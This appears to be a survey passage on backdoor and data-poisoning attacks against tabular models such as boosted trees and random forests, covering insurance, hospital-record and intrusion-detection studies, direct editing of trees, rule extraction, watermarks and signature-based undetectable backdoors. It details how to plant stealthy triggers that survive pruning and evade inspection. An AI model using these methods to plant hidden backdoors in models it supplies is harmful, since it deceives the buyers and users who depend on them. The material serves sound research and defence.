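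With 10 of 2,000 rows poisoned, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of triggered attacks in CIC-IDS2017 as benign, and TabICL classified 99.7% as benign. On N-BaIoT, the rates were 100% and 99.7%. Even with 20% of the rows poisoned, both models were at least 99.8% accurate on clean CIC-IDS2017 traffic. The position of the trigger columns made little difference.

The trigger uses extreme values, so capping the values in each column would probably stop it. Removing the poisoned rows also removes the backdoor immediately, because the network itself has not learned anything from them.

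In the same experiment, the backdoor's success rate against XGBoost was zero at every poisoning rate, but Nassiri and colleagues trained XGBoost only on clean rows. The result therefore shows only that this trigger doesn't make an unpoisoned XGBoost model mistake attacks for normal traffic, and is not evidence that XGBoost resists poisoning.

Nassiri and colleagues also considered an attacker who can only choose which genuine rows the model receives. Filling up to 20% of the examples with rows that lie close to the opposite class caused no systematic loss of accuracy. This attack has no trigger, and other ways of choosing the rows might work better.

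### Missing values in health records

An attacker can plant a trigger in hospital data without adding unusual values. Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) started with a more conventional trigger in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital stays, to train models that predict whether a patient in intensive care will die. Each of the 21,139 records contains 17 measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure, for each of the first 48 hours.

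Joe and colleagues used a trigger made of random noise that follows each measurement's usual pattern over time. A patient's height stays nearly constant, for example, while blood pressure may vary. With up to 5% of the data poisoned and the labels changed, the strongest version of the trigger succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron and an LSTM (a neural network that reads the hours in order). With weaker triggers, the LSTM was harder to backdoor than the other two. The researchers suspect that it relies mostly on the last few hours, so only part of the trigger affects it.

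About 57% of the values in these records are missing, because staff can't measure everything every hour. Models often also receive a mask, a table that marks which values staff measured. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used a particular mask as the trigger. The attacker deletes some values and fills in others to give a record the chosen pattern of gaps. A neural network trained on real masks generates this pattern, so it resembles those in ordinary records.

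This trigger was much easier to learn. On the linear model, it succeeded 98% of the time with 0.4% of the training data poisoned (at most 85 patients), while the noise trigger needed 3% for the same result. The trigger fixes all 816 entries (48 × 17) of the mask, so a linear model can spread the required shift over hundreds of small weights, which regularisation barely penalises.

Joe and colleagues also tried to restrict the backdoor to patients who weigh more than 80 kg. They added records of lighter patients that contained the trigger but had correct labels, so that the models would learn to ignore the trigger in lighter patients. When the aim was to make dying patients look likely to survive, the restriction worked less well on the linear model and the multilayer perceptron than on the two networks that process the hourly data in order. This is understandable for the linear model, which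 adds the effects of the trigger and body weight separately and can't make one depend on the other.

Neither study included trees. Joe and colleagues note that their attack is hard to carry out on models that don't use masks, but it may work on XGBoost without one. XGBoost learns at each split which branch a row with a missing value should take, so it can respond to missing values directly. Later research on the same hospital data, such as *BadCLM* (2024), turned to language models.

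*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* lists radiology technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators among those with enough access to poison the data. It also calculates that if 50 institutions each contributed 20,000 records and one of them included 250 poisoned records, only 0.025% of the total would be poisoned. That rate is much lower than in the mortality experiments, and the example was not tested.

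### Boosted trees trained by several organisations

Hospitals or banks that can't share their data can train a model together through federated learning, in which each organisation keeps its own rows or columns. Pleiter and colleagues adapted their out-of-range trigger from Xie and colleagues' attack on federated learning. In that attack, three malicious participants each planted two of the six trigger columns in a jointly trained neural network.

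Boosted trees have federated versions as well. In SecureBoost, which adapts XGBoost, the organisations hold different columns about the same people and only one of them has the labels. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes how they choose a split:

1. The organisation with the labels encrypts statistics about the model's current errors and sends them to its partners.
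2. Each partner adds up these statistics for every split that its own columns allow and returns the encrypted totals.
3. The organisation with the labels decrypts the totals and picks the best split.

According to *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), a malicious partner controls its part of the input at prediction time as well as during training, so it can apply the backdoor trigger whenever it likes. But it can't see the labels, so it doesn't know which rows belong to the target class. It might get around this by putting the trigger only on the rows of a few people whose outcomes it knows, such as customers it planted itself.

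No one seems to have tested such a backdoor on federated boosted trees. Research on these systems has concentrated on privacy. *TimberStrike* (2025), for instance, describes an attack in which one participant reconstructs the others' training data from the trees' thresholds and decision paths. A participant who wanted to plant a backdoor could use the same information to find values that are rare in the other participants' data.

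## Insurance models: one dataset where the attack worked and one where it failed

An attacker who wants cheaper insurance cannot enter arbitrary customer data, because a false statement about age or place of residence can void the contract. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at the German insurer Debeka, therefore built their triggers from ordinary customer details. In their scenario, a dishonest broker or local branch adds a few false records to the training data so that certain customers later get lower premiums or certain claims pass a fraud check. They trained LightGBM and a deep neural network on two public datasets, one on health insurance and one on car insurance.

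### Health claims: a few rows are enough

The health models predict how much a customer will claim, using 12 details such as age, smoking, city and job. This is a regression task, so the output is a number instead of a class. The training data covered 11,123 customers.

Kühlem and colleagues wrote three attack rows by hand. One describes a 20-year-old smoker with heart disease who works as an accountant in York and claims 12,645, which is low for a smoker. The disease, the city and the job form the pattern, and the other details are filler. To test the backdoor, they made 20 altered copies of the row that kept the pattern and changed most of the rest. They then took the median prediction, so they report no attack success rate.

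Adding a single row roughly halved both models' predictions for the attack row. The median prediction for the altered copies also fell quickly. The other two patterns worked similarly, as did using different filler in each added row, although the trees' prediction for the attack row then fell more slowly. Overall accuracy did not fall, even with 30 added rows.

The halved prediction is partly memorisation, since the attack row was in the training data. The altered copies are better evidence, but their ages and weights stay close to the original row's. Kühlem and colleagues do not report predictions for similar customers without the pattern, so it is unclear how much the models learned about accountants in York rather than about the filler.

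One false row could affect the trees even though this LightGBM model required at least 27 rows per leaf, probably because boosting repeats the correction many times. If the model already fits the other 26 rows in a leaf, the leaf's average error is 1/27 of the false row's error. With the model's step size of 0.225, each tree then removes about 0.8% of the false row's remaining error, and 100 trees remove 57% of the original error. In practice, later trees would undo some of this for the other rows, but the model had at least 129 trees.

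### Car insurance fraud: hundreds of rows and little effect

The fraud models classify claims as fraudulent or legitimate. The dataset contains 15,420 claims, 6% of which were fraudulent, and the models were trained on 12,335 of the claims. The attack rows were labelled legitimate, and the attack worked if the predicted probability of fraud fell below 0.5.

Kühlem and colleagues usually had to add at least 200 identical rows before the model stopped flagging even the attack row. The most successful pattern used very rare values, including Mercedes, a make with only three cars in the training data. The network stopped flagging this attack row after 40 copies, but it took more than 200 before it stopped flagging the altered versions, and the trees took even more. Another pattern never worked on the altered versions. An insurer that removes duplicates before training would reduce all these copies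 to one.

Varied rows avoided that problem but worked even less well. None of the three patterns worked on the trees, even with 1,000 added rows, or 7.5% of the enlarged training set. The network eventually passed the Mercedes attack row, but the pattern was still unreliable with 1,000 rows. Kühlem and colleagues also wrote a program to search for better attack rows, but it found none that were much more effective.

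The *Tabdoor* and *CatBack* attacks on XGBoost usually did far better with much less poison.

### Why the two datasets differ

Kühlem and colleagues suggest that rare category values made the health models easier to attack. The health data contain 91 cities, 35 jobs and 10 entries for disease, which gives 31,850 combinations for only 11,123 customers. Most combinations therefore never occur, so there are no correctly labelled rows with those combinations to counteract the attacker's. But one successful health pattern used only sex, weight, body mass index, blood pressure and exercise, and included no rare category. In the fraud data, using the rare value Mercedes helped, but the attacker still needed hundreds of rows.

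The number of features is a weaker explanation. The fraud trees had 30 inputs instead of 12, so a trigger that uses only a few of them may have less influence on the prediction. But LightGBM learned an eight-feature trigger in malware data with 2,351 features.

The fraud models' bias towards flagging claims probably matters more. Kühlem and colleagues wanted to miss as few frauds as possible, so they gave each fraudulent training row about 60 times the weight of a legitimate one. Their LightGBM model then caught 88 of the 92 frauds in the test set by flagging 727 of 1,542 claims. If a leaf contains one fraudulent row, an attacker needs roughly 60 legitimate rows to outweigh it. In the network the ratio was 16, which may be why it was somewhat easier to fool. They did not train models with other weights or try to make legitimate claims look fraudulent, so this explanation remains untested.

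The type of task may also contribute. The health models minimise squared error, so a row has more influence on the model when its prediction error is larger. If the model predicts 30,000 for a customer whose recorded claim is 12,645, the error is about eight times the model's typical error of 2,200. In a fraud model, no row's error can exceed 1. The attacker's goal is also easier in regression, because any fall in the predicted claim is useful, while the attacker gains nothing if a fraud score drops from 0.9 to 0.6.

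### Model complexity

Kühlem and colleagues also tested whether model complexity matters by simplifying the health models and making the fraud models more complex, then adding identical attack rows.

| Model | Change | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Health, trees | at most 41, 25 or 10 leaves per tree | weaker with fewer leaves |
| Health, network | 52,291, 14,371 or 2,641 parameters | no clear difference |
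| Fraud, trees | at most 52, 100 or 150 leaves per tree | no notable difference |
| Fraud, trees ("highly complex") | at most 500 leaves, at least 20 rows per leaf instead of 170, over three times as many trees | much stronger |
| Fraud, network | 701, 11,501 or 43,001 parameters | slightly stronger in the largest |

Network size explains little of the difference in vulnerability between the datasets. The health network was still vulnerable with 2,641 parameters, while the fraud network became only slightly easier to attack with 43,001.

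Complexity matters more for the trees, much as weak regularisation made linear models easier to backdoor. The minimum leaf size can explain why raising the leaf limit had no effect on the fraud trees. Kühlem and colleagues added artificial fraud cases to balance the classes, which brought the training set to about 15,000 rows, and each tree used a random 36% of them. Each leaf needed at least 170 rows, so a tree could have only about 32 leaves and never reached the original limit of 52. The health trees could have had more than 280 leaves, so their limit of 41 did restrict them.

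The minimum leaf size probably also protected the fraud trees. The attacker would have to add about 470 poisoned rows for 170 to end up in one tree's sample. With fewer, the poisoned rows have to share a leaf with real claims, including heavily weighted frauds. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the attack with 1,000 varied rows also failed. The highly complex model differed in several settings, so the experiment doesn't show which of them made it vulnerable.

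These runs measured only the prediction for the attack row, so they show that complex trees memorise a false row more easily, but not how well the pattern works on other customers. Kühlem and colleagues call the effect on the health trees slight.

### A trigger or a subgroup?

Kühlem and colleagues acknowledge that the border between backdoors and attacks without a trigger is unclear in the insurance case. A white square on a digit is clearly a trigger because the attacker adds it to the image, but an accountant in York with heart disease has those attributes without the attacker adding anything.

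Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe a related attack. The attacker adds mislabelled examples of a natural group to the training data, and the model then misclassifies other members of that group, even though their own data is unchanged. They tested this on a small neural network that predicts income from census data, with groups defined by education, race and gender. When they added as many poisoned rows as the group had members, the error rate rose by 46.7 percentage points in the worst-hit group and by an average of 14.8 points across the ten worst-hit groups. The worst-group figure is unreliable, since it fell to 25.0 points when they doubled the number of poisoned rows.

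The theory behind these attacks applies to trees. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) consider a learner whose answer for each group depends only on that group's training rows. It picks the group's most common label, so an attacker who flips more than half of the labels controls the answer. A leaf in a classification tree does the same with the training rows that reach it. Gupta and colleagues did not test trees, but in 1,626 experiments on image and text networks, they found that larger models were more vulnerable to subgroup attacks.

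The two attacks differ in how many correct rows the attacker has to outweigh. If a group has 100 members in the training data, the poisoned rows have to outweigh those members' labels, but if the combination of attributes never occurs, a few poisoned rows may be enough. The York pattern is probably an almost empty subgroup, which would make it behave like a trigger during training. However, Gupta and colleagues report that *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found no correlation between a group's size and its vulnerability for linear SVMs on the census data.

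When the attacker uses the backdoor, the York pattern works more like a subgroup, because a broker can look for customers who match it but can't change an existing customer's city or disease. Kühlem and colleagues conclude that an attacker would probably need several backdoors to gain much. A pattern based on weight would be more practical, since a customer can misstate their weight slightly without raising suspicion.

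### Other backdoors in regression models

The health model seems to be the only published example of a backdoor in regression trees, and nobody seems to have tested regression forests. Forests are probably vulnerable too, based on a rough calculation. Each tree in a standard forest trains on rows drawn at random with replacement, so any given row has about a 63% chance of being included. If the trees are fully grown and a triggered input always lands in the poisoned row's leaf in each tree trained on that row, the forest's average moves about 63% of the way to the false value. In practice, the input would miss that leaf in many trees, so one poisoned row would shift the average less.

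There is more evidence for other regression models. *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* (2021) reports success rates above 90% on a neural network after adding 2,000 or 4,000 poisoned examples. In *Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression* (2024), Simonov attacked linear regression on house prices and on doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The trigger was a combination of ordinary value ranges that covered roughly a tenth of the data, and the attacker changed only the recorded prices or doses. This is closer to a subgroup attack by the distinction above.

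Poisoning between 1% and 7% of the data raised the predicted prices and doses for the trigger group to several times their original level. For house prices, the error on clean data also rose, which makes the attack easier to notice. Simonov also tested a simple defence that removes rows whose recorded value is unusually far from the model's prediction. On the warfarin data, its F1 score for finding poisoned rows was 0.98 at a poisoning rate of 2.9% but only 0.70 at 6.9%, because the model had begun to fit the false values. Poisoned rows might be even harder to find with boosted trees, since one row was enough to shift the health model's prediction.

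Peinemann and colleagues prove that the attack that needs only one poisoned row also works on linear regression, and they confirm it on voice recordings of Parkinson's patients and measurements of abalone, a sea snail. Regression is harder to attack than classification for two reasons. The poisoned row affects the model less as the prediction approaches the false value, so the row has to be somewhat larger. The attacker also wants a specific number, rather than any prediction on the right side of a boundary, and so has to adjust the strength of the trigger for each input. This adjustment works best if the attacker can query the poisoned model.

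The defence that splits the training data among many models also works for regression, with the median of their predictions replacing the vote. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) prove how many poisoned rows the median can withstand. Suppose 80 out of 101 models predict a claim of at least 20,000. The median stays at or above 20,000 as long as 51 models do, and each added row can corrupt only one model, so 29 poisoned rows cannot bring it below that. The method works with any type of model, including regression trees. In their experiments, they guaranteed up to half of the predictions against changes to 1% of the training data. For the health data, 1% would be 111 rows, far more than Kühlem and colleagues needed, but no one seems to have tried the defence on an insurance model.

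## Writing a backdoor directly into a finished tree ensemble

A supplier who trains the model, or anyone who can change its file, can write a backdoor rule into it directly, whereas the insurance broker has to slip false records into the training data and hope that the model learns the right pattern. In *Embedding and extraction of knowledge in tree ensemble classifiers*, Huang, Zhao and Huang (2021) developed two ways to embed such a rule in decision trees and random forests, and one way to extract it, all of which are part of the EKiML tool. They call the rule "knowledge" because a hospital could use the same methods to add a doctor's expertise to a model trained on few patients.

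### A trigger as a logical rule

Huang and colleagues write a backdoor as

(f₁ ∈ [l₁, u₁]) ∧ … ∧ (f_k ∈ [l_k, u_k]) ⇒ y,

where f₁ to f_k are the trigger features, each l and u are the lowest and highest values allowed, ∧ means "and", and y is the target class. The other features can have any value. The loan backdoor would be "requested amount ∈ [20,137, 20,137] ⇒ approve". A white square would be nine conditions, each requiring one corner pixel to be close to 1.

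They set three criteria for a successful backdoor:

- **Preservation:** accuracy on clean test inputs stays about the same.
- **Verifiability:** the model gives the target class for every test input with the trigger, so the success rate is 100%.
- **Stealthiness:** it is hard to tell the altered model from the original.

The same kind of rule can also protect a model. If the ranges cover every feature and surround one known input, the rule gives all inputs close to it the same answer, so an attacker can't evade the model by making small changes to that input. On data from a Microsoft malware competition, such rules raised the share of nearby inputs that kept their label from 72.5% to 100%, while clean accuracy fell from 71.0% to 69.4%.

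### Sorting the paths of a tree

A path is the series of tests between the top of a tree and one of its leaves. Both methods start by sorting the paths by how they relate to the rule:

- Some paths test none of the trigger features, so a triggered input can take them.
- Some test at least one trigger feature but are compatible with the trigger values, so a triggered input can take them too.
- Some contradict the trigger values, so a triggered input never takes them.

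The backdoor works every time if all the paths open to a triggered input end in the target class.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of flowers from three species. Their rule is "sepal width = 2.5 and petal width = 0.7 ⇒ versicolor". The original tree has eight paths.

| Tests on the path | Answer | Relation to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| petal length at most 2.6 | setosa | tests no trigger feature |
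| petal length 2.6 to 4.95, petal width at most 1.65 | versicolor | compatible |
| petal length above 4.95, petal width at most 1.55 | virginica | compatible |
| five other paths, all with petal width above 1.55 | versicolor or virginica | contradict the rule |

A triggered flower can therefore end up in one of three leaves. Two of them don't give the answer the attacker wants, so the attacker has to change only the paths to those two.

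### Retraining until every path obeys

The first method adds training examples where the tree still disobeys the rule.

1. For each path that a triggered input can take and that gives the wrong answer, pick a random training example that reaches its leaf.
2. Copy the example, write the trigger values into the copy, label it as the target class and add it to the training data.
3. Retrain the tree and sort its paths again.
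4. Repeat until no disobedient paths remain, or until a set number of rounds is over.

In the Iris example, the retrained tree separates setosa by a petal width of at most 0.65, just below the trigger value, instead of by petal length. It also has a new test at a petal width of 1.05 on the path to the virginica leaf. It classifies every flower with a petal width of 0.7 as versicolor, whatever its sepal width. The tree learned a broader rule than the attacker's because one of the two trigger features was enough to fit the added examples.

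Huang and colleagues call this the black-box method, although the attacker has to read the trained tree after every round. In a random forest, the attacker also adds the examples after each tree has drawn its random sample of the data. The method therefore suits a dishonest supplier better than an outsider who can only submit data. It may fail because each retraining can rearrange the tree and create new paths that don't follow the backdoor rule.

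### Adding nodes to the finished tree

The second method edits the tree and needs no retraining. Suppose the rule requires a feature to have the value b, and let ε be a small number. The attacker picks an existing node and inserts two tests above it:

- Is the feature at most b − ε? If so, continue to the old node.
- If not, is it at most b + ε? If so, go to a new leaf that gives the target class. Otherwise, continue to the old node.

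Inputs outside the narrow range get the same answer as before. Two branches now lead to the old node, so in an ordinary tree file everything below it would appear twice.

To choose where to make the edit, Huang and colleagues' algorithm starts at the leaf of a disobedient path and moves up. A node qualifies if all paths through it are disobedient and the part of the tree below it leaves at least one trigger feature untested. The algorithm then picks one of the qualifying nodes at random. An insertion higher in the tree corrects many paths at once. The restrictions keep the edit away from paths that triggered inputs never take and limit the tree's added depth to two levels. Unlike retraining, this method guarantees that the tree gives the attacker's chosen label for every triggered input.

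### How many trees have to change

Each insertion tests only one trigger feature, so the rule is too broad in a single tree. The tree could classify an iris with a sepal width of 2.5 as versicolor even if its petal width is far from 0.7.

In a forest, the attacker can make the rule narrower by dividing the trigger features among the trees. In a forest of n trees, the attacker changes ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 of them, or 51 out of 100. A triggered input meets all the conditions, so all 51 trees vote for the target class, giving it a majority. Fewer altered trees would often be enough, because some of the others may vote for the target class anyway, but 51 guarantees a majority. Suppose 26 of the altered trees test petal width and 25 test sepal width. A clean virginica flower with a sepal width of 2.5 loses at most 25 votes. If 90 trees voted for virginica before, at least 65 still do.

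Huang and colleagues expect the editing method to work on XGBoost too, since it needs only the finished trees, but they tested it only on single trees and random forests. The majority rule would not apply to XGBoost, because boosted trees add up their outputs instead of voting. An attacker could give one new leaf a value large enough to outweigh all the other trees, though that value would look unusual in the model file. For regression forests, which average their trees' outputs, Huang and colleagues suggest changing every tree.

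### Results on six datasets

They planted 20 rules in models for each dataset. Each rule used randomly chosen features, values from those features' normal ranges and a random target class. Both methods averaged a 100% success rate over the 20 rules on every dataset. The table shows the other results for random forests.

| Dataset | Trees | Clean accuracy: original / retrained / edited | Trigger-only baseline | Time: retraining / editing |
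|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 100 | 95.4 / 95.3 / 95.4% | 36.4% | 0.1 / 0.06 s |
| Breast cancer | 200 | 95.2 / 95.1 / 95.2% | 47.5% | 1.5 / 0.6 s |
| Cod-RNA (RNA sequences) | 100 | 96.1 / 96.1 / 96.1% | 30.5% | 383 / 49 s |
| MNIST | 200 | 94.3 / 94.3 / 94.3% | 9.6% | 15,261 / 1,831 s |
| Sensorless (motor signals) | 200 | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.0% | 9.2% | 1,001 / 173 s |
| Microsoft malware | 300 | 71.0 / 71.0 / 71.0% | 56.2% | 1,289 / 489 s |

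This is one of the few experiments on trees with a trigger-only baseline. The 9.6% on MNIST roughly equals the share of inputs that already belonged to the target class, so almost all of the remaining success there comes from the backdoor.

On MNIST, the retraining method added about 2,500 poisoned examples per tree, or 4% of the training data, whereas Vos and colleagues' tree learned a mark in the corner from about one poisoned image. The retraining method probably needed more because its triggers used ordinary values of random features, and because it continues until every path implements the backdoor.

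A single MNIST tree had, on average, about 3,130 paths that violated the backdoor rule, and editing corrected them all with fewer than four insertions. Editing increased the tree's depth from 20 to 22, while retraining left it at 20. Single trees lost slightly more accuracy than forests, but the largest drop, from retraining on Iris, was only 0.8 percentage points.

The difference between retraining and editing grew when Huang and colleagues planted several rules at once. With nine rules in the Sensorless forest, the success rate was 88.9% after retraining and still 100% after editing. But each rule added by editing can make the trees two levels deeper.

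### Whether the change shows

To test stealthiness, Huang and colleagues used reduced error pruning, a standard way to simplify trees. It replaces a branch with a single leaf if this does not lower accuracy on clean validation data. After pruning, the attack success rate was still 100% on all six datasets for the edited forests, and between 88.6% and 100% for the retrained ones. An insertion high in the tree is hard to remove this way because pruning would have to replace everything below it as well. Huang and colleagues did not try the leaf pruning that Bachl and colleagues used on intrusion detectors, which removes unused leaves one at a time and might work better.

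The experiments also did not test whether an inspector could find the backdoor by reading the file. An edited forest with 100 trees and a two-feature rule would contain about 25 trees with the same pair of closely spaced thresholds, b − ε and b + ε, and a short program could search for this repetition. Saved scikit-learn trees also record how many training rows reached each node, so the attacker would have to invent plausible counts for the new leaves. A careful attacker could do that and vary the thresholds, but the experiments did not test how well this would work.

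### Extracting the rule with a logic solver

The rule is harder to find than to plant because the defender does not know which features to look at. Huang and colleagues use an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once and, if so, gives an example. In principle, a defender could use one to search for a small set of feature values that forces the forest to predict one class regardless of the other features.

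An input takes one path through each tree, and together these paths form a joint path. A forest of 100 trees with 20 leaves each has 20¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, although most are impossible because their conditions contradict each other. Because there are so many combinations, Huang and colleagues narrow the search.

1. Collect inputs that take unusual paths compared with the training data. (The next section covers this way of detecting single triggered inputs.)
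2. Record the joint paths of these suspicious inputs.
3. Ask the solver for ways to move a training example onto one of these joint paths by changing only a few features, at most three in the experiments.
4. Take the change that comes up most often as the rule.

They planted one rule per dataset and tried to recover it. The percentages in the table show how often the rule they recovered from the retrained forest produced the target class. For the edited forests, the figure was always 100%.

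| Dataset | Trigger features | Found in edited forest | Found in retrained forest | Time: edited / retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 2 | both | one (76.7%) | 19 / 5 s |
| Breast cancer | 3 | all | one (51.8%) | 507 / 439 s |
| Cod-RNA | 2 | both and an extra one | both and an extra one (100%) | 27 / 21 min |
| MNIST | 3 | all | all (100%) | 8.7 / 6.4 h |
| Sensorless | 2 | both | one (86.6%) | 30 / 29 min |
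| Microsoft malware | 2 | both and an extra one | both and an extra one (100%) | 3.7 / 3.4 h |

Extraction worked well on the edited forests. The retrained forests had learned looser versions of the rules, as in the Iris example, so they often contained no exact rule to find. On the breast cancer data, the recovered rule was barely better than the 47.5% average for random rules.

But the defender had a large advantage because half of the 100 inputs they screened already contained the trigger. This might be realistic for a bank that has recorded many fraudulent applications, but a buyer who inspects a model before using it has no such inputs.

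In a worked example in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, however, extraction recovered only part of the planted rule. The task is to recognise activities such as walking or sitting from 561 features of smartphone sensor data. EKiML took 44 seconds to plant a three-feature rule in a single decision tree by adding 184 examples to a training set of about 7,200. Extraction took 115 seconds and produced 16 candidate rules. All of them contained one of the true features, a few contained a second, and none contained the third. Most also included a feature that was not part of the rule.

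### What the hardness proof covers

Huang and colleagues conclude that trees are much easier to attack than to defend. Planting a rule takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They prove that extracting a rule is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method that worked in every case would also give polynomial-time solutions to a large family of well-known problems for which none is known.

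The proof starts from one of these puzzles, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to set each letter to true or false so that every clause holds. The proof turns each clause into a small tree that outputs "true" if the clause holds. For n clauses, it adds n − 1 trees that always output "false", so the majority vote can be "true" only if all n clause trees output "true". With three clauses, for example, three of the five trees must output "true". Finding an input that makes the forest output "true" therefore solves the puzzle.

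This argument needs the full set of joint paths, which can grow exponentially with the number of trees. The extraction experiments used far fewer, since 100 inputs have at most 100 joint paths. With so few, the question in step 3 is easy to answer. Each joint path sets a lower and an upper limit for every feature, so a program only has to count how many features of a training example lie outside the limits. For 100 joint paths and 60,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels, this takes about 5 billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The 8.7 hours on MNIST were probably due more to the use of a general-purpose solver than to the difficulty of the task.

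The measured times don't suggest an exponential gap either. On the breast cancer data, with 398 training rows, extracting a rule from an edited forest took about 900 times as long as planting one. On MNIST, with 60,000 rows, it took only 17 times as long.

A defender without any suspicious inputs has to search the whole forest, so the hardness result matters more in that case. But it is a worst-case result: unless the famous puzzles turn out to be easy, no method is fast on every possible forest, including forests built to encode puzzles. A forest trained on loan data may be far easier to search.

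The related problem of deciding whether a small change to an input can fool a forest is also NP-hard in general. Yet *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) describes an exact check for random forests and XGBoost models trained on a corrected version of the CIC-IDS2017 traffic data. The check certifies a malicious flow if no permitted change to it can bring the model's score below the detection threshold. This search is narrower than one for an unknown trigger because it covers only inputs near a known flow, but it shows that exact answers are possible for models trained on real data.

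### Hidden marks that prove ownership

A company that suspects a competitor of using a stolen copy of its model can look for a watermark, a hidden behaviour that only the owner knows about. A watermark is technically close to a backdoor. *Watermarking Decision Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2024) presents one for random forests. The owner picks a signature of zeros and ones, one digit per tree, and a random set of training rows. Trees with a 0 must classify all these rows correctly, and trees with a 1 must get them all wrong. The weight of these rows is increased during training until every tree matches its digit. To prove ownership, the owner shows that the trees in the suspected copy produce the same pattern of right and wrong answers.

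Unlike a backdoor, the mark affects only the chosen rows, and adding a pattern to other inputs does not extend it to them. Marking 2% of the training rows reduced accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

Trees that have to memorise errors tend to grow larger, so Calzavara and colleagues limit the size of all the trees to hide the difference. They consider the result secure against detection, but some information seems to leak. Guessing each tree's digit from its depth was right for 57 of 90 trees on digit images and 46 of 70 on breast cancer data, somewhat better than chance. On a third dataset, ijcnn1, it was right for half of the 80 trees. If an attacker forces only some of the trees to learn a backdoor, an inspector might find similar traces.

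They also prove that forging a watermark is NP-hard, again using 3-SAT. A forger makes up a signature and has to find inputs on which the trees happen to answer in that pattern. Calzavara and colleagues tried this with Z3, the same solver that EKiML uses, and the difficulty varied a lot:

- On images of the digits 2 and 6, Z3 could forge about as many inputs as the owner had marked, but only if it could change pixels by 0.7 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The forged images were visibly distorted.
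- On the breast cancer data, it found at most 14% as many, even with changes of up to 0.9.
- On ijcnn1, a single signature took more than four hours with changes of up to 0.3. This forest had more than twice as many leaves as the other two.

The solver thus worked on the digits even though the problem is provably hard, but it was slow on the larger forest. Someone searching a forest for a backdoor should probably expect the same kind of variation.

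Watermarks for boosted trees need a different method, because each tree depends on the earlier ones. *Robust Watermarking on Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Chung, Lao and Zhao, 2025) uses in-place updating, the method from *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* for adding rows to a finished model. At each node, the algorithm checks whether the current split is still the best one with the new rows included. If not, it retrains the part of the tree below that node. Finally, it updates the leaf values. The number of trees stays the same, so a defender has no added trees to remove.

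Chung and colleagues then trained the marked models further on other data. When the marked rows equalled 1% of the training set and were ones the model had been least sure about, 97% to 100% of the successful marks survived on average. When the rows were chosen at random, 78% to 82% survived. These marks apply to single inputs rather than to a trigger, but their survival suggests that updating a boosted model with clean data may not remove a backdoor either.

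A watermark can also reveal whether someone has changed the model. In *Integrity Authentication in Tree Models*, Zhao, Lao and Li (2022) add such a watermark to finished boosted trees without any data or retraining. They look for inputs on which the two highest-scoring classes are almost tied, then slightly change the value in one leaf to reverse their order. Finding the best such inputs is NP-hard, but a random search found enough good ones within about 20 seconds on all 20 datasets. Zhao and colleagues report that at most 0.08% of test predictions changed, although on one small dataset 1 in 462 did, or about 0.2%.

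To check the seal, the owner sends the secret inputs to the model and compares its answers with the original ones. Adding or removing trees changed between 25% and 75% of the answers. But an inserted backdoor branch would probably go unnoticed, because it changes the answer only within a narrow range of input values, and the secret inputs are unlikely to fall in that range. A buyer who has the file can instead compare its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the whole file, with the one the supplier publishes. This reveals any change made in transit, but not a backdoor the supplier inserted.

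## When a backdoor can be detected in principle

A buyer who doesn't trust the supplier has to inspect the model itself, and a clever attacker may evade any particular inspection method. Two theoretical papers address whether any method could work. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors evade every efficient inspection of a model. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) consider an easier task, in which the defender judges one input at a time, and prove that the defender can do this quickly for decision trees.

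### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of programs. The first trains a model and produces a secret key, and the second uses the key to change the model's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish dishonestly trained models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than guessing. Measuring accuracy is a polynomial-time test, so an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably lower accuracy on unaltered inputs.

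Undetectability has a weaker and a stronger form. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if defenders cannot detect it by submitting inputs and seeing the answers. It is white-box undetectable if they still cannot detect it when they can also read every parameter and the training data.

### A trigger that only the attacker can produce

The black-box construction starts from a checksum. The attacker divides the features into groups and secretly chooses "odd" or "even" for each one. The backdoor activates if the number of positive values in every group matches the choice for that group. With 20 groups, about one random input in a million (2⁻²⁰) activates it, but the attacker can make any input do so by changing the sign of at most 20 values. Testing the model will almost never reveal the trigger, but anyone who reads the model or collects enough triggered inputs can find the rule.

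Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. The attacker treats each input as three parts: most of the data w, one bit y for the desired answer, and some bits σ that can hold a signature. The backdoored model gives

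- the answer y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and
- the original model's answer otherwise.

To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the rest of the input and writes the signature into σ. In an image, σ could be the lowest bits of several hundred pixels. A loan application with five fields has much less room for a signature.

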